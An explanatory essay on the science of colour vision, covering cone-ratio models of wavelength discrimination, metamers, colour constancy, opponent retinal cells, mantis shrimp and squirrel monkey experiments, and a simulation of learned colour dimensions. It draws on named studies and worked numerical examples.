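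The prediction for unknown intensity fell within one standard deviation of the observers' average at most wavelengths. Zhaoping and colleagues also tried the formula for known intensity, again with one free parameter. Its prediction was off by more than one standard deviation at most wavelengths, and its threshold at the red end was far too small. Since both versions used the same cones and the same number of parameters, this is good evidence that people face the confusion between wavelength and intensity that the subtracted term describes. Letting the proportions of the cones vary as well improved the prediction further, but this improvement is less impressive because extra parameters nearly always give a better fit.

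The fit describes the shape of the curve but gives little information about its height. According to Zhaoping and colleagues, an ideal observer would typically need less than a tenth of the photons that people need in tasks like this. The nervous system therefore wastes most of the available information, but seems to waste about the same fraction at every wavelength.

Da Fonseca and Samengo reached a similar conclusion about mixtures. They used measurements that David MacAdam published in 1942, which show how far each of 25 colours must move in each direction on a chromaticity diagram before an observer notices. Random variation in the three catches accounted for 87% of the differences among these regions in size, shape and orientation, by a measure of similarity that they devised. They fitted the light level and the proportion of S cones, and the best-fitting proportion was a realistic 2.1%.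 Their theory also implies that four times as much light should halve the smallest noticeable difference. They report that experiments agree at the lower end of the cones' working range of intensities. In brighter light the rule fails, so something other than photon noise must limit discrimination there.

### Where discrimination fails

Wavelength discrimination gets much worse at the ends of the spectrum because only one kind of cone absorbs much light there. At the far red end, the M and S cones barely respond. A slightly longer wavelength reduces the light the L cones absorb, but the observer can cancel that change by raising the intensity. The eye can therefore hardly distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in intensity, much like an eye with only rods.

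Discrimination can also fail at about 460 nm, where L and M cones both absorb some light but their catches rise together. L/M is at its minimum there, so it barely changes with wavelength, and with only these two types of cone the bracket in the formula is close to zero. S cones normally prevent this because S/M is changing quickly, but the very centre of the retina has almost none. Zhaoping and colleagues suggest that some experiments found an extra peak in the threshold near 460 nm because their discs were so small that the light reached too few S cones. This fits earlier studies, which found much worse discrimination near this wavelength with small discs and in people without S cones.

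Da Fonseca and Samengo give nearly the opposite explanation for a peak at about 450 nm. In their calculation, the peak appears only if S cones make up at least 5% of the total. The explanations differ because Da Fonseca and Samengo use the formula for known intensity. The slope of the S curve is zero at its peak, so if we know the intensity, S cones give no information there, although they help on either side. If we don't know the intensity, S cones remain useful at their peak, because the L and M catches are rising while the S catch stays level. Zhaoping and colleagues' explanation better fits how people do the task, and the results with small discs support it. However, neither paper has counts of the cones in the observers' own eyes, so what causes the peak in any one person's data is uncertain.

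### Seeing wavelengths with two types of cone

For people with only two working types of cone, each sum in the formula has two terms instead of three. Zhaoping and colleagues predicted these people's thresholds by assuming that cones of the remaining types replace the missing ones.

At long wavelengths, people without L cones (protanopes) or M cones (deuteranopes) should need much larger wavelength differences than other people to tell two lights apart. They have only one ratio to use, S/M or S/L, and the S catch is close to zero beyond the green part of the spectrum. In an online exercise from Oxford University Press's *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, a 600 nm light at 50% intensity and a 550 nm light at 70% produce the same responses in the S and L cones that remain when the M cones are removed. Many people with red–green colour blindness do confuse such lights. They should still discriminate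 wavelengths well in the blue-green, where their remaining ratio changes quickly.

People without S cones (tritanopes) should have the opposite difficulty. The L/M ratio changes steadily across yellow and orange wavelengths, so their thresholds should be nearly normal there and very large at short wavelengths.

Observations of people with two types of cone agree with this pattern. The predicted sizes of the largest thresholds are less reliable, as Zhaoping and colleagues acknowledge, because the formula assumes that the two wavelengths are close together. When two wavelengths must differ by tens of nanometres before an observer can tell them apart, the slopes at one do not reliably predict what happens at the other.

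### What the sensitivity curves must be like

The shares can reveal small changes in wavelength only if the sensitivity curves overlap. If each type of cone absorbed light only in its own separate band, one share would be 100% throughout that band, and the shares would show only which band a wavelength was in.

The curves must also differ in shape, in the sense that one is not just a taller or shorter copy of another. If the M curve were half as high as the L curve at every wavelength, L/M would always be 2. Adding M cones would then increase the number of absorbed photons and still give no information about wavelength. Curves of identical form with peaks at different wavelengths are enough to avoid this, since their ratio changes along the spectrum. We can see the requirement in the formula by rewriting its bracket as

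Σ *s* · (*s*′/*s* − *g*)²

where *g* = Σ*s*′/Σ*s* as before. The quantity *s*′/*s* is the proportional change in a catch per nanometre. The bracket is zero only when every type of cone that absorbs the light has the same proportional change, and in that case the ratios stay constant.

An additional type of cone therefore improves wavelength discrimination only if its sensitivity curve is different enough from the others. Da Fonseca and Samengo calculated discrimination thresholds for a finch with four types of cone, whose peaks are spread fairly evenly from 368 to 565 nm, and predicted fine discrimination that extends into the ultraviolet. For a hypothetical person with a fourth type of cone that peaks at 555 nm, between the M and L cones, they predicted almost the same thresholds as for someone with three types. The person with four types might still distinguish mixtures of wavelengths that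 look identical to everyone else.

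## What do three cones still leave ambiguous?

Different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same responses in all three types of cone, for the same reason that a change in intensity can offset a change in wavelength in one type. Each type of cone reduces a spectrum, which is 31 numbers when recorded every 10 nm, to one weighted sum. If a change to the spectrum leaves all three sums the same, no cone responds differently, so comparing the cones cannot reveal the change.

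### Yellow without yellow light

Suppose the L and M cones have these sensitivities to three lights, each of a single wavelength:

| | L cone | M cone |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0.9 | 0.2 |

S cones absorb almost nothing at these wavelengths, so we can leave them out. Yellow at an intensity of 100 gives catches of 100 in the L cone and 50 in the M cone. Green at intensity *g* and red at intensity *r* together give the same catches if

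0.6*g* + 0.9*r* = 100

0.8*g* + 0.2*r* = 50

The solution is *g* = 41.7 and *r* = 83.3. The green light supplies 25 of the L catch and 33.3 of the M catch, and the red light supplies the remaining 75 and 16.7. L/M is 0.75 for the green light alone and 4.5 for the red light alone. The mixture and the yellow light are metamers, and both have an L/M of 2.

An L/M of 2 therefore identifies yellow light only if we already know that the light has a single wavelength. Otherwise, estimating wavelength from the ratio would give "yellow" even for a mixture that contains no yellow light, and absorbing more photons would only make the wrong answer more precise. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* (Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with real lights, in which a 580 nm yellow looks identical to a suitable mixture of 560 nm and 620 nm.

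Replacing the yellow light with the mixture adds 41.7 of green and 83.3 of red and removes 100 of yellow, which leaves each cone's catch unchanged. Colour scientists call such a change a metameric black. Making half the change also leaves the catches unchanged, so yellow at 50, green at 20.8 and red at 41.7 is a third light that matches the other two. With three lights and two types of cone, there is only one independent change of this kind, but with 31 wavelengths and three types of cone there are 28.

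Screens depend on metamers. A typical screen has only red, green and blue sources, and it shows yellow by lighting the red and green ones together. The light from a picture of a lemon can have a very different spectrum from the light of a real lemon, because the screen only has to reproduce the three cone catches. It can't do this for every light, since some matches would need a negative amount of one of the sources.

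A match holds only for receptors with particular sensitivity curves, so a camera or another person may distinguish two lights that look identical to you. *Enhancing human color vision by breaking binocular redundancy* (2017) describes a device that puts a different filter in front of each eye, so that the S cones in the two eyes differ in effective sensitivity. The two eyes together then work roughly as if they had four types of cone, and some metamers become distinguishable. Even then, infinitely many spectra match any given colour. To measure the improvement, the paper compares the volumes that matching spectra occupy in the space of possible spectra, with and without the filters.

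Some colours have more metamers than others because a surface can't reflect less than 0% or more than 100% of the light at any wavelength. Only one reflectance gives a perfect white (100% everywhere), while a mid-grey can come from many combinations of peaks and troughs. *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors* reports this pattern for an ordinary camera with three types of sensor. The number of spectra that the paper's reconstruction method found for a colour fell roughly exponentially with the colour's distance from mid-grey. The rate of decline is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 12.3).

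### How often do different surfaces match?

At each wavelength, the light that a surface sends to the eye is the intensity of the lighting multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. Two different surfaces can therefore match in colour under one lamp and differ under another.

If a white lamp gives out green, yellow and red light at an intensity of 100 each, a surface P that reflects 60% of the yellow light and nothing else gives catches of 60 in the L cone and 30 in the M cone. A surface Q that reflects 25% of the green and 50% of the red gives the same catches. Under a redder lamp, with green at 50, yellow at 100 and red at 150, P still gives 60 and 30, but Q gives 75 and 25. For the same reason, two fabrics that match in a shop can clash at home. *One-to-Many Spectral Upsampling of Reflectances and Transmittances* (2023) uses the effect in computer graphics. One of its patterns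 uses two spectra that both look purple in standard daylight but look different under a fluorescent lamp, and another image contains a photograph of a cat that is hidden in daylight.

P and Q are extreme cases because their reflectances jump from one wavelength to the next. Most real objects, natural or man-made, have fairly smooth reflectance spectra, as *Optimized Multi-Spectral Filter Array Based Imaging of Natural Scenes* notes. This makes metamers less common. For two surfaces to match for two types of cone, one has to reflect more than the other in the green, less in the yellow and more again in the red, so their reflectance curves cross at least twice. For three types of cone, the curves usually have to cross at least three times. Smooth curves can hardly cross that often within 300 nm unless they stay close together, and then the surfaces will look similar under most other lighting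 too.

Smoothness doesn't rule metamers out. *Hyperspectral recovery from RGB images using Gaussian Processes* (2018) cites a finding that combinations of eight characteristic spectra can represent 1,257 colour chips from the Munsell Book of Color well. Eight is far fewer than 31, but still more than the number of cone types, which is three.

Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006) reported the best-known measurements in *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*. They photographed 50 outdoor scenes in northern Portugal with a camera that recorded a spectrum at every point, in 10 nm steps from 400 to 720 nm. They drew 3,000 points at random from each scene, giving about 4.5 million pairs per scene. They then calculated how each pair would look under bluish daylight, like that from the north sky, and under yellowish daylight, like that from a low sun. They used a standard colour-difference formula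 to work out which pairs an observer could distinguish after adapting fully to each light.

| | Scenes with mostly vegetation | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that match in bluish daylight | 0.026% of all pairs | 0.037% of all pairs |
| Of these, pairs that differ noticeably in yellowish daylight | 65% | 52% |
| Of these, pairs that differ by at least four times the threshold | 4% | 1.5% |

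(These are averages on a logarithmic scale.)

Metameric pairs made up only about one in ten thousand to one in a million of all pairs, depending on how large a difference counted. That figure is a little misleading, because two surfaces picked at random rarely match. For someone who sees two matching surfaces and wonders whether they are the same material, the lower rows of the table are the relevant ones, and they are much less reassuring. But the 65% and 52% include many pairs that were just below the threshold in one daylight and just above it in the other, so I put more weight on the last row, which counts only clear mismatches.

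Foster and colleagues found no exact matches. The catches in each pair they counted as a match differed by too little for an observer to notice, so in practice the loss depends on the precision of vision as well as the number of cone types. Clear mismatches were more common among plants, possibly because chlorophylls and carotenoids have several separate absorption peaks, which make the spectra of leaves less smooth.

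Morimoto and colleagues used 20,132 measured reflectances, including those of flowers, fruits, leaves, skin and many man-made objects, after removing near-duplicates. About 6 pairs in 100,000 were indistinguishable to a simulated observer with three types of cone. Without M cones, about 89 pairs in 100,000 were indistinguishable, 14 times as many, but the observer could still distinguish most pairs.

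They also simulated an observer tilting the two surfaces. Outdoors, a surface that faces the sun receives a different spectrum from one that faces blue sky, so each tilt produces new responses from the same three types of cone. Tilting separated 88.5% of the metameric pairs in outdoor lighting and 81.5% indoors. The simulated surfaces were flat and matt, and no people took part, so we don't know how much of this information human vision uses.

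### Brown, and other limits of the ratio

Even exact ratios don't determine the colour a person sees. The University of Colorado's *Color Perception* describes a demonstration in which a piece of paper looks bright orange against a black background and brown against a white one. The paper reflects the same light in both cases, so orange and brown occupy the same point in the triangle of L, M and S shares. The shares leave out the total catch, but adding it back wouldn't separate the two colours here, because the total catch from the paper is also the same. The difference comes from how bright the paper is compared with its surroundings.

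Shinomori and Werner (2023), in *Perception of brown with variation in center chromaticity and surround luminance*, call brown a contrast colour that depends on both chromatic and achromatic signals. Their observers saw two small discs with bright surrounds and chose the better example of brown. Brown may be more than a dim yellow or orange. Bright surroundings make a grey patch look darker and a yellowish patch look both darker and brown. Vincent (2017), in *Partial independence of brightness induction and brown induction suggests a two-stage model*, asks whether one mechanism produces both effects and concludes that they are partly independent.

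Intensity can also change the hue of a light seen by itself. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) calls this the *Bezold–Brücke phenomenon* and defines it as a change in hue when luminance changes but chromaticity stays constant. As intensity rises, lights with wavelengths below 510 nm look bluer and those above 510 nm look yellower. A few wavelengths keep the same hue over a wide range of intensities.

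Part of the cause may be that the cones' responses level off in bright light, which changes the ratios between them. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Bimler, Paramei and Izmailov (2009) found similar shifts of hue when they made a coloured patch look darker by changing only its surroundings.

Lights that look neither reddish nor greenish can also differ in their L/M ratios. Most people can find two such lights, a yellow at about 575 nm and a blue at about 470 nm. Mollon points out that, according to modern estimates of the cone sensitivities, L/M cannot have the same value at both. Redness and greenness must therefore depend on something besides L/M, and the S cones are an obvious candidate.

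### When the lighting changes

A change of lighting alters the ratios at every point in a scene. Take the white lamp and the redder lamp again, with a sheet of white paper that reflects everything and a greenish paper that reflects 80% of the green light, 60% of the yellow and 40% of the red:

| | L and M catches, white lamp | L/M | L and M catches, redder lamp | L/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 250, 150 | 1.67 | 265, 120 | 2.21 |
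| Greenish paper | 144, 102 | 1.41 | 138, 74 | 1.86 |
| Greenish ÷ white | 0.576, 0.680 | 0.85 | 0.521, 0.617 | 0.84 |

The greenish paper under the redder lamp has a higher L/M than the white paper under the white lamp, so anyone who judged the papers by L/M alone would think the greenish one was redder. The calculation in the last row removes nearly all of this error. It divides the greenish paper's L catch by the white paper's, does the same for the M catches, and then takes the ratio of the two results.

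Vision can do something similar by adapting. If each type of cone becomes less sensitive in proportion to its own recent average catch, a redder lamp makes the L cones less sensitive relative to the M cones, which offsets the lamp's effect. Colour scientists call this von Kries scaling. It doesn't require white paper, but it is reliable only if the average catches change mainly because of the lighting.

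Mollon describes evidence for separate adaptation from experiments by W. S. Stiles. Stiles showed a brief flash of one wavelength on a large steady background of another, and measured how bright the flash had to be for an observer to detect it. Brighter backgrounds raised this threshold. When he changed the background's wavelength, the curve of threshold against background intensity often kept its shape and shifted along the intensity axis, as we should expect if the cones that detect the flash adapt only to the photons they absorb. But Stiles found too many changes of shape to explain with three independent mechanisms, and proposed three different blue-sensitive ones. By 1982 most researchers instead thought that one type of cone's adaptation depends to a limited extent on what the others absorb.

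Comparing places in the scene is another way to discount the lighting. The 0.576 in the table is the ratio of the L catches from two pieces of paper, so it compares one type of cone at two places, whereas L/M compares two types at one place. Nascimento, Ferreira and Foster (2002), in *Statistics of Spatial Cone-Excitation Ratios in Natural Scenes*, report that such spatial ratios hardly change with the lighting for large sets of natural surfaces. In the example they fall by about a tenth, from 0.576 to 0.521 for the L cones and from 0.680 to 0.617 for the M cones.

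Neither method can keep P and Q matched. Under the redder lamp their L catches are 60 and 75, and scaling the L cones multiplies both by the same factor, so they stay unequal. Colour constancy can also fail for less extreme surfaces. Foster and Reeves, in *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments*, simulated changes of daylight in 50 outdoor scenes. In 60% of the scenes, the estimated colour changed noticeably over at least 5% of the surface area, even for an adapted observer.

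Outdoors, the lighting also changes unevenly as shadows move and the sun strikes surfaces at new angles. In *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, Foster (2025) compared pairs of images of 18 scenes taken 1 to 15 minutes apart. Of the pairs of surfaces that matched in the first image, a median of 63% differed noticeably in the second, and 6% differed by more than four times the threshold for noticing a difference. When he instead simulated a change from bluish to yellowish daylight in the same scenes, the figures were 26% and 0.016%. Metamerism is therefore a fairly small part of why surfaces are hard to recognise by colour outdoors.

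Adapting separately to each small region would discount more of these uneven changes. But Foster notes that a local change in lighting can be almost indistinguishable from a change in the surface, so a visual system that cancelled such lighting changes would also miss some surface changes. This is the same kind of ambiguity as a single cone's, because at any one point the product of lighting and reflectance stays the same if one doubles and the other halves.

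In laboratory tests, people correct for much, but not all, of a change in lighting. In *The rosy-fingered dawn*, Reeves cites an average of 74% over 60 studies, on a scale where 0% means no correction and 100% means perfect correction. Such scores can overstate how well a person corrects for lighting. One participant in a 1991 study scored 78% on this scale and 95% on another common one, although his matches for four of the five hues fell well short of constancy.

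The result of a colour constancy experiment also depends on what observers are asked to judge. Foster's review of colour constancy credits a 1986 matching experiment by Arend and Reeves with separating how a colour looks from what an observer infers about the surface. Someone can see that a sheet of paper looks pink at dawn and still correctly judge that it is white.

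## Does the visual system compare the cones, and what if nothing does?

The ratios between the cones' catches would carry information about wavelength even if nothing were connected to the cones. To see colour, an animal also needs a later stage whose output depends on those ratios. Human wavelength thresholds follow what the ratios predict, so people must have such a stage, but the thresholds do not show where it is or how it works.

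Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio (2003), in *Animal colour vision*, write that having several types of receptor is "not sufficient for colour vision". They define colour vision by what an animal can distinguish, so it has to be tested through behaviour. In 1888 John Lubbock reported that water fleas, which swim towards light, prefer yellow light to a white light that is more intense at every wavelength. Every receptor absorbs more of the white light, so a water flea that added up its receptors' signals and swam towards the larger total would choose the white. The preference for yellow suggests that the signal from at least one type of receptor makes a water flea less likely to swim towards a light.

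Karl von Frisch found clearer evidence in honeybees in 1914. After he fed them sugar solution on a blue card, they could pick out blue from 30 shades of grey. Yet bees detect motion without using colour. The brain can therefore compare signals from the same eye for one task but not for another.

### Cells that set one cone against another

In people and other primates, the comparison starts in the retina. Signals pass from the cones through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Most of the fibres that serve vision end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station on the way to the visual cortex. Many ganglion cells and LGN cells are *opponent cells*, meaning that some types of cone excite them and others inhibit them. *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex* describes two comparisons, one between L and M cones and one between S cones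 and the combined signal of L and M cones. Physiologists often call these the red/green and blue/yellow channels.

Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie (1984), in *Chromatic mechanisms in lateral geniculate nucleus of macaque*, introduced a way of measuring how much each type of cone contributes to a cell. Suppose a cell simply adds up weighted cone signals. When one light replaces another, the cell's response changes by

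*a*·ΔL + *b*·ΔM + *c*·ΔS

where ΔL, ΔM and ΔS are the changes in the three cone signals, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the cell's weights. Some exchanges make this sum zero, so the cell does not respond to them. If the weights are 1, −1 and 0, for instance, the cell ignores any exchange that raises L and M equally, and any exchange that changes only S. An experimenter who finds which exchanges leave a cell silent can therefore work out the proportions of its weights. In macaque monkeys, the cells' preferences clustered around two directions, which correspond to the two comparisons.

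The comparison of L with M may need no special wiring. Near the centre of gaze, the most common ganglion cells, called midget cells, probably receive most of their excitation or inhibition from a single cone. A ring of surrounding cones has the opposite effect. The ring seems to draw on whatever cones are nearby. Suppose two-thirds of those are L cones and one-third are M cones, and that the ring as a whole has the same weight as the centre. A cell with an L cone at its centre then computes

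L − (⅔L + ⅓M) = ⅓(L − M)

and a cell with an M cone at its centre computes

M − (⅔L + ⅓M) = ⅔(M − L)

Both cells compare L with M, although nothing has sorted the cones by type. Further from the centre of gaze, each cell's centre draws on several cones. Opponency weakens as the mix of L and M cones in the cell's centre becomes more like the mix in its ring, and recordings do show weaker opponency, on average, further from the centre of gaze.

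S cones have more specialised connections. One type of intermediate cell collects their signals and passes them to ganglion cells that S cones excite and L and M cones inhibit. Tailby, Solomon and Lennie (2008), in *Functional Asymmetries in Visual Pathways Carrying S-Cone Signals in Macaque*, recorded LGN cells that S cones excite and LGN cells that S cones inhibit, and found that the two kinds differed in several important ways. M cones also inhibit many of the cells that S cones inhibit, while L cones excite them, so "S against L+M" describes the first kind much better than the second.

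### How can a difference stand in for a ratio?

An opponent cell subtracts, but the ratio is what stays constant when a light dims. The blue-green light A and the orange light B from the earlier example show the problem:

| | L catch | M catch | L − M | log L − log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 100 | 40 | 80 | −40 | −0.30 |
| A at 200 | 80 | 160 | −80 | −0.30 |
| B at 100 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.30 |
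| B at 200 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 0.30 |

The plain difference has the right sign for each light, but its size doubles when the intensity doubles. The difference between the logarithms depends only on the light, because

log L − log M = log(L/M)

If the cones' responses were logarithmic, a cell that subtracted one cone's response from another's would compute the logarithm of the ratio exactly. Real cones' responses are roughly logarithmic only at intermediate intensities.

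Von Kries scaling, in which each type of cone adapts to its own average catch, gets closer to the ratio under ordinary conditions. Suppose the average is 100 for both L and M cones. A patch with catches of 110 and 95 then gives a difference of 1.10 − 0.95 = 0.15, almost the same as the natural logarithm of 110/95, which is 0.147. If the light over the whole scene doubles, the catches and the averages double too, and the difference is still 0.15 once the cones have adapted.

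This works only for patches that differ little from the average. If the patch alone becomes twice as bright, its catches are 220 and 190. The ratio is unchanged, but the difference is now 2.20 − 1.90 = 0.30, because adaptation removes the effect of a change in the general level of light but not of a local change.

A later stage could remove the local effect too if it also received the sum. For A, (L − M)/(L + M) is −40/120 at the lower intensity and −80/240 at the higher one, both of which equal −⅓. Sums and differences lose no information if there are enough of them. Kelber and colleagues point out that an eye with *n* types of receptor needs *n* independent signals after the receptors to keep all the information. For human cones, L + M, L − M and S − (L + M) would be enough, because we can solve for L, M and S from those three numbers.

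### Why subtract before sending the signals?

Gershon Buchsbaum and Allan Gottschalk proposed in 1983 that subtracting cone signals in the retina reduces redundancy, which would be useful even if the brain could recover the same three numbers from the raw signals. The L and M curves overlap so much that the two signals nearly always rise and fall together, so sending both separately means sending much of the same information twice.

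Suppose, for illustration, that the L and M signals each vary across a scene with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Their sum, which mostly reflects brightness, has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9 and a standard deviation of 1.97. Their difference, which reflects colour, has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated.

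Suppose that each route from the eye to the brain adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the retina sends L and M separately, the brain can add or subtract them, but the noise from both routes combines to a standard deviation of 0.14 in either result. The brightness signal is 14 times as large as this noise, and the colour signal only 2.2 times. If the retina computes the sum and difference first, it can amplify the small difference to a standard deviation of 1 before sending it, and reduce the sum to the same size. Both signals are then 10 times as large as the noise, which makes brightness a little less precise and colour much more precise. By Shannon's formula for signals with a normal distribution, each pair of signals now carries 6.7 bits instead of 5.1.

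The argument depends on where the noise comes from. Noise from the cones, including random variation in the number of photons, is already present when the retina subtracts cone signals, so amplifying the difference amplifies that noise too.

The midget cells also fit the argument only partly. *Color responses of the human lateral geniculate nucleus* notes that the LGN cells they supply respond to brightness differences as well as colour, with good spatial resolution. There are also far more of them than colour vision alone seems to need. A ring of inhibition around each cone helps detect edges, so the comparison of L with M may have begun as a side effect of seeing fine detail. Efficient transmission would still be a benefit, but it may not be why the circuit exists.

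### An opponent cell is ambiguous too

An opponent cell has only one output, so many different lights can produce the same response. For example, a cell that computes L − M can respond identically to light A and a third light, C. The L cone's sensitivity to C is 0.6 and the M cone's is 0.7, so at an intensity of 400, C gives catches of 240 and 280. The difference is −40, the same as for A at 100, although L/M is 0.86 for C and 0.5 for A.

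The arrangement of the cones adds another ambiguity. A cell might subtract the average catch of the M cones around it from the catch of a single L cone at its centre. A large reddish light that gives each L cone a catch of 100 and each M cone a catch of 50 produces a difference of 50. A tiny white spot that falls only on the centre, with a catch of 50 there, produces the same difference. The visual system needs other cells to distinguish a change of colour from a change of brightness over a small area.

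The two types of opponent cell are therefore not detectors of redness and blueness. Ewald Hering argued in 1878 that colour appearance rests on two opposed pairs, red with green and blue with yellow. The cells' preferred directions do not line up well with these pairs. Pure red lies close to the L − M direction, but the yellow, green and blue that people judge to be pure lie away from both directions. Violet light also looks reddish, which the ganglion cells' sensitivities do not predict. *NICE*, a computational study of colour naming, takes the mismatch as a sign of further, non-linear transformations later in the visual pathway. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive these signals, cells' colour preferences are spread over many directions.

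### Does the brain use what reaches it?

Recordings from opponent cells show that the brain receives comparisons between cones. Some of the best behavioural evidence on whether animals use these comparisons comes from damage to the pathway. *Color responses of the human lateral geniculate nucleus* cites earlier work showing that destroying the LGN layers that receive the midget cells' signals drastically reduces monkeys' sensitivity to colour. Colour vision evidently needs these cells, though the result does not show how later stages interpret their activity.

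Some of the information that reaches the LGN seems to go unused. Horwitz (2021), in *Temporal filtering of luminance and chromaticity in macaque visual cortex*, compared signals in the LGN with monkeys' ability to detect flickering lights. The lights flickered either in brightness, with the L and M signals rising and falling together, or in colour, with one rising as the other fell. At low flicker rates, the monkeys were about as sensitive as their LGN cells. At high rates, the cells were about seven times as sensitive as the monkeys, for both kinds of flicker. An experimenter with electrodes in the LGN could therefore detect rapid colour changes that the monkey does not report. Similarly, a separate program trained to read a property from an artificial network's activations can detect information that the network does not use.

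### Mantis shrimps

Mantis shrimps have more types of colour receptor than almost any other animal. Kelber and colleagues list species with at least 12 types, whose peak sensitivities run from 315 nm in the ultraviolet to 654 nm in the red. If the animals compared the signals of neighbouring types precisely, they should distinguish wavelengths only a few nanometres apart across this range.

Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested this in 2014 by training mantis shrimps to associate light of one wavelength with food, then offering them a choice between that light and another. The animals chose the trained light reliably when the wavelengths were far apart, but not when the difference shrank to somewhere between 12 and 25 nm. People, with only three types of cone, can distinguish much smaller differences over most of the visible spectrum.

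Thoen and colleagues concluded that mantis shrimps do not compare receptors through opponent cells as other animals do. They proposed that the animal scans its eyes across an object and recognises a colour from the pattern of receptors that respond. Such a system could be fast and need little computation, but it would be worse at telling similar colours apart.

The spacing of the receptors makes this plausible. Twelve peaks between 315 and 654 nm are about 31 nm apart on average, so an animal that registered only which type responded most strongly would have thresholds of roughly the size observed. But finding the strongest of twelve responses still requires comparing them, and the result, like the ratios, would tolerate changes of intensity. The shrimps seem not to measure the ratios precisely.

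The evidence that mantis shrimps lack opponent processing is indirect. A threshold measured with food rewards is only the smallest difference that the animal acted on in that task, and an animal can use colour for one purpose and ignore it for another, as the bees do. Mantis shrimps might also have noisy receptors, which would make the thresholds coarser even if the visual system compared the receptors well. The coarse thresholds fit the absence of opponent processing well, but they do not rule out a comparison that some other behaviour uses.

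### Adding a pigment to an adult eye

Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone, so they confuse some colours with grey. Katherine Mancuso and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had given two adult males a third pigment. They used a virus to carry the gene for the human L pigment into the retina, where some of the M cones began to produce it. The monkeys had to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones. After about 20 weeks, when the new pigment had reached high levels, they began to find patches in colours they had previously confused with grey. The improvement lasted for more than two years.

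The treatment added information to signals the brain already received, and the monkeys' choices show that the brain used it. Researchers disagree about what changed inside the monkeys. One interpretation is that the animals gained a new dimension of colour, with something like our sensations of red and green. On this view, the existing circuits were enough, because a midget cell with a treated cone at its centre and untreated cones around it automatically compares L with M.

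A more cautious interpretation is that the monkeys could tell more colours apart without having any new colour sensations. Before the treatment, one blue-green gave the same S/M ratio as grey, so the two looked alike. Afterwards, in some parts of the retina, cells that had compared S with M compared S with a different mixture of pigments. The blue-green could then have looked slightly bluish or yellowish in some places and grey in others, and an animal could have found the patch by its mottled appearance.

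Colour matching would not easily show which of these interpretations is right. Two lights with the same M and S catches but different L catches produce different patterns across the treated retina. The monkey could distinguish them whether it experienced a new colour or a new texture, so either way it would need three primaries to match any light. By Kelber and colleagues' behavioural definition, the monkeys gained a new dimension of colour vision, and the dispute is about the mechanism and what the monkeys experience. When researchers stimulate single cones in people, they can at least ask the observer what the light looks like.

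### Can a brain learn how many types of cone it has?

The treated monkeys' brains received no information about which cones had changed. Even in an ordinary eye, nothing labels the L and M cones, which are scattered more or less at random. In *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, Kotani and Ng (2025) asked whether a brain could work out the number of colour dimensions from optic-nerve signals alone.

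They simulated a patch of retina with 256 × 256 cones, of which 63% were L, 32% M and 5% S. Its input came from 900 photographs that recorded a full spectrum at every point. The simulation included photon noise, inhibition between neighbouring cones, nerve impulses and small random eye movements. A model of the cortex received only the resulting signals. At the start, it had no information about the cones' types or positions, or the strength of the inhibition between them. It predicted how the signals would change after each small eye movement and adjusted itself to reduce its errors.

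This task requires colour because an eye movement can shift the image of a point from an L cone to an M cone. With the sensitivities used earlier, a yellow point that gives the L cone a catch of 100 gives the M cone 50, while a green point that gives the L cone 60 gives the M cone 80. The shift halves the signal for yellow and raises it by a third for green, so no fixed correction works for both. To predict the change, the model has to represent something about the point's colour and each cone's sensitivity.

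Kotani and Ng then gave the trained model a simulated Maxwell colour-matching test. They showed it two patches of light at random places on the retina and measured the difference between its internal representations of them. They took the smallest number of primaries that could match every test wavelength as the number of colour dimensions. This number equalled the number of cone types in retinas with one, two, three and four types. With the ordinary human retina, the model represented one dimension early in training, then two, and finally three. It still reached three when they changed the proportions of the cones.

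When Kotani and Ng removed the cortical processing and tested the raw cone signals, they found only one dimension, although the retina still had three types of cone. They take this as evidence that some kind of inference in the cortex is necessary. But the control shows only that neighbouring cones must be combined in some way, because each point on the retina has only one type of cone and the test requires matching patches at different places. A fixed circuit that pooled neighbouring cones and kept their types separate might also pass the test, and the controls did not include one. The simulation shows that learning could produce the right number of dimensions, but not that real brains use learning to do so.

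They also simulated the squirrel monkey experiment by changing about 60% of the M cones in a retina that had only M and S cones. Immediately after the change, the model still had two colour dimensions, and it reached three only after further learning. The result was the same whether the altered cones contained pure L pigment, equal amounts of L and M, or proportions that varied from cone to cone. This matters because the real treatment left both pigments in the affected cones, in amounts that are hard to determine.

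The real monkeys may not have needed further learning, but the timing of their improvement doesn't settle the question. They improved at about the time the new pigment reached high levels, which existing circuits would easily explain. But the pigment built up over weeks, so the monkeys could also have been learning as it increased.

With a fourth type of cone that peaked at 506 nm, as in a pigeon, the model developed four dimensions from ordinary scenes. When the cone instead peaked at 545 nm, between the human M and L peaks, the model stayed at three until the researchers added artificial colours that varied the four cone signals as independently as possible. Under ordinary lights, the 545 nm cone's signal is so close to a mixture of the M and L signals that it gives a later stage very little extra information, as with da Fonseca and Samengo's hypothetical fourth cone.

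## What do people see when single cones, or only one kind of cone, are stimulated?

A monkey's choices can show that it distinguishes two lights, but a person can also describe how they look. Since 2005, vision scientists have asked people to name the colours of flashes so small that most of the light enters one or a few cones. Such a flash gives the brain almost nothing to compare, so the reported colour is a clue to how the visual system handles missing information.

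### How to put light on a chosen cone

The eye's optics blur a point of light over a dozen or more cones. Even during a steady stare, the eye also moves constantly over distances much larger than a cone.

Adaptive optics removes most of the blur. The lens and cornea distort infrared light reflected from the retina as it leaves the eye. A sensor measures the distortion, and a flexible mirror changes shape to cancel it. Visible light sent into the eye off the same mirror then focuses sharply on the retina.

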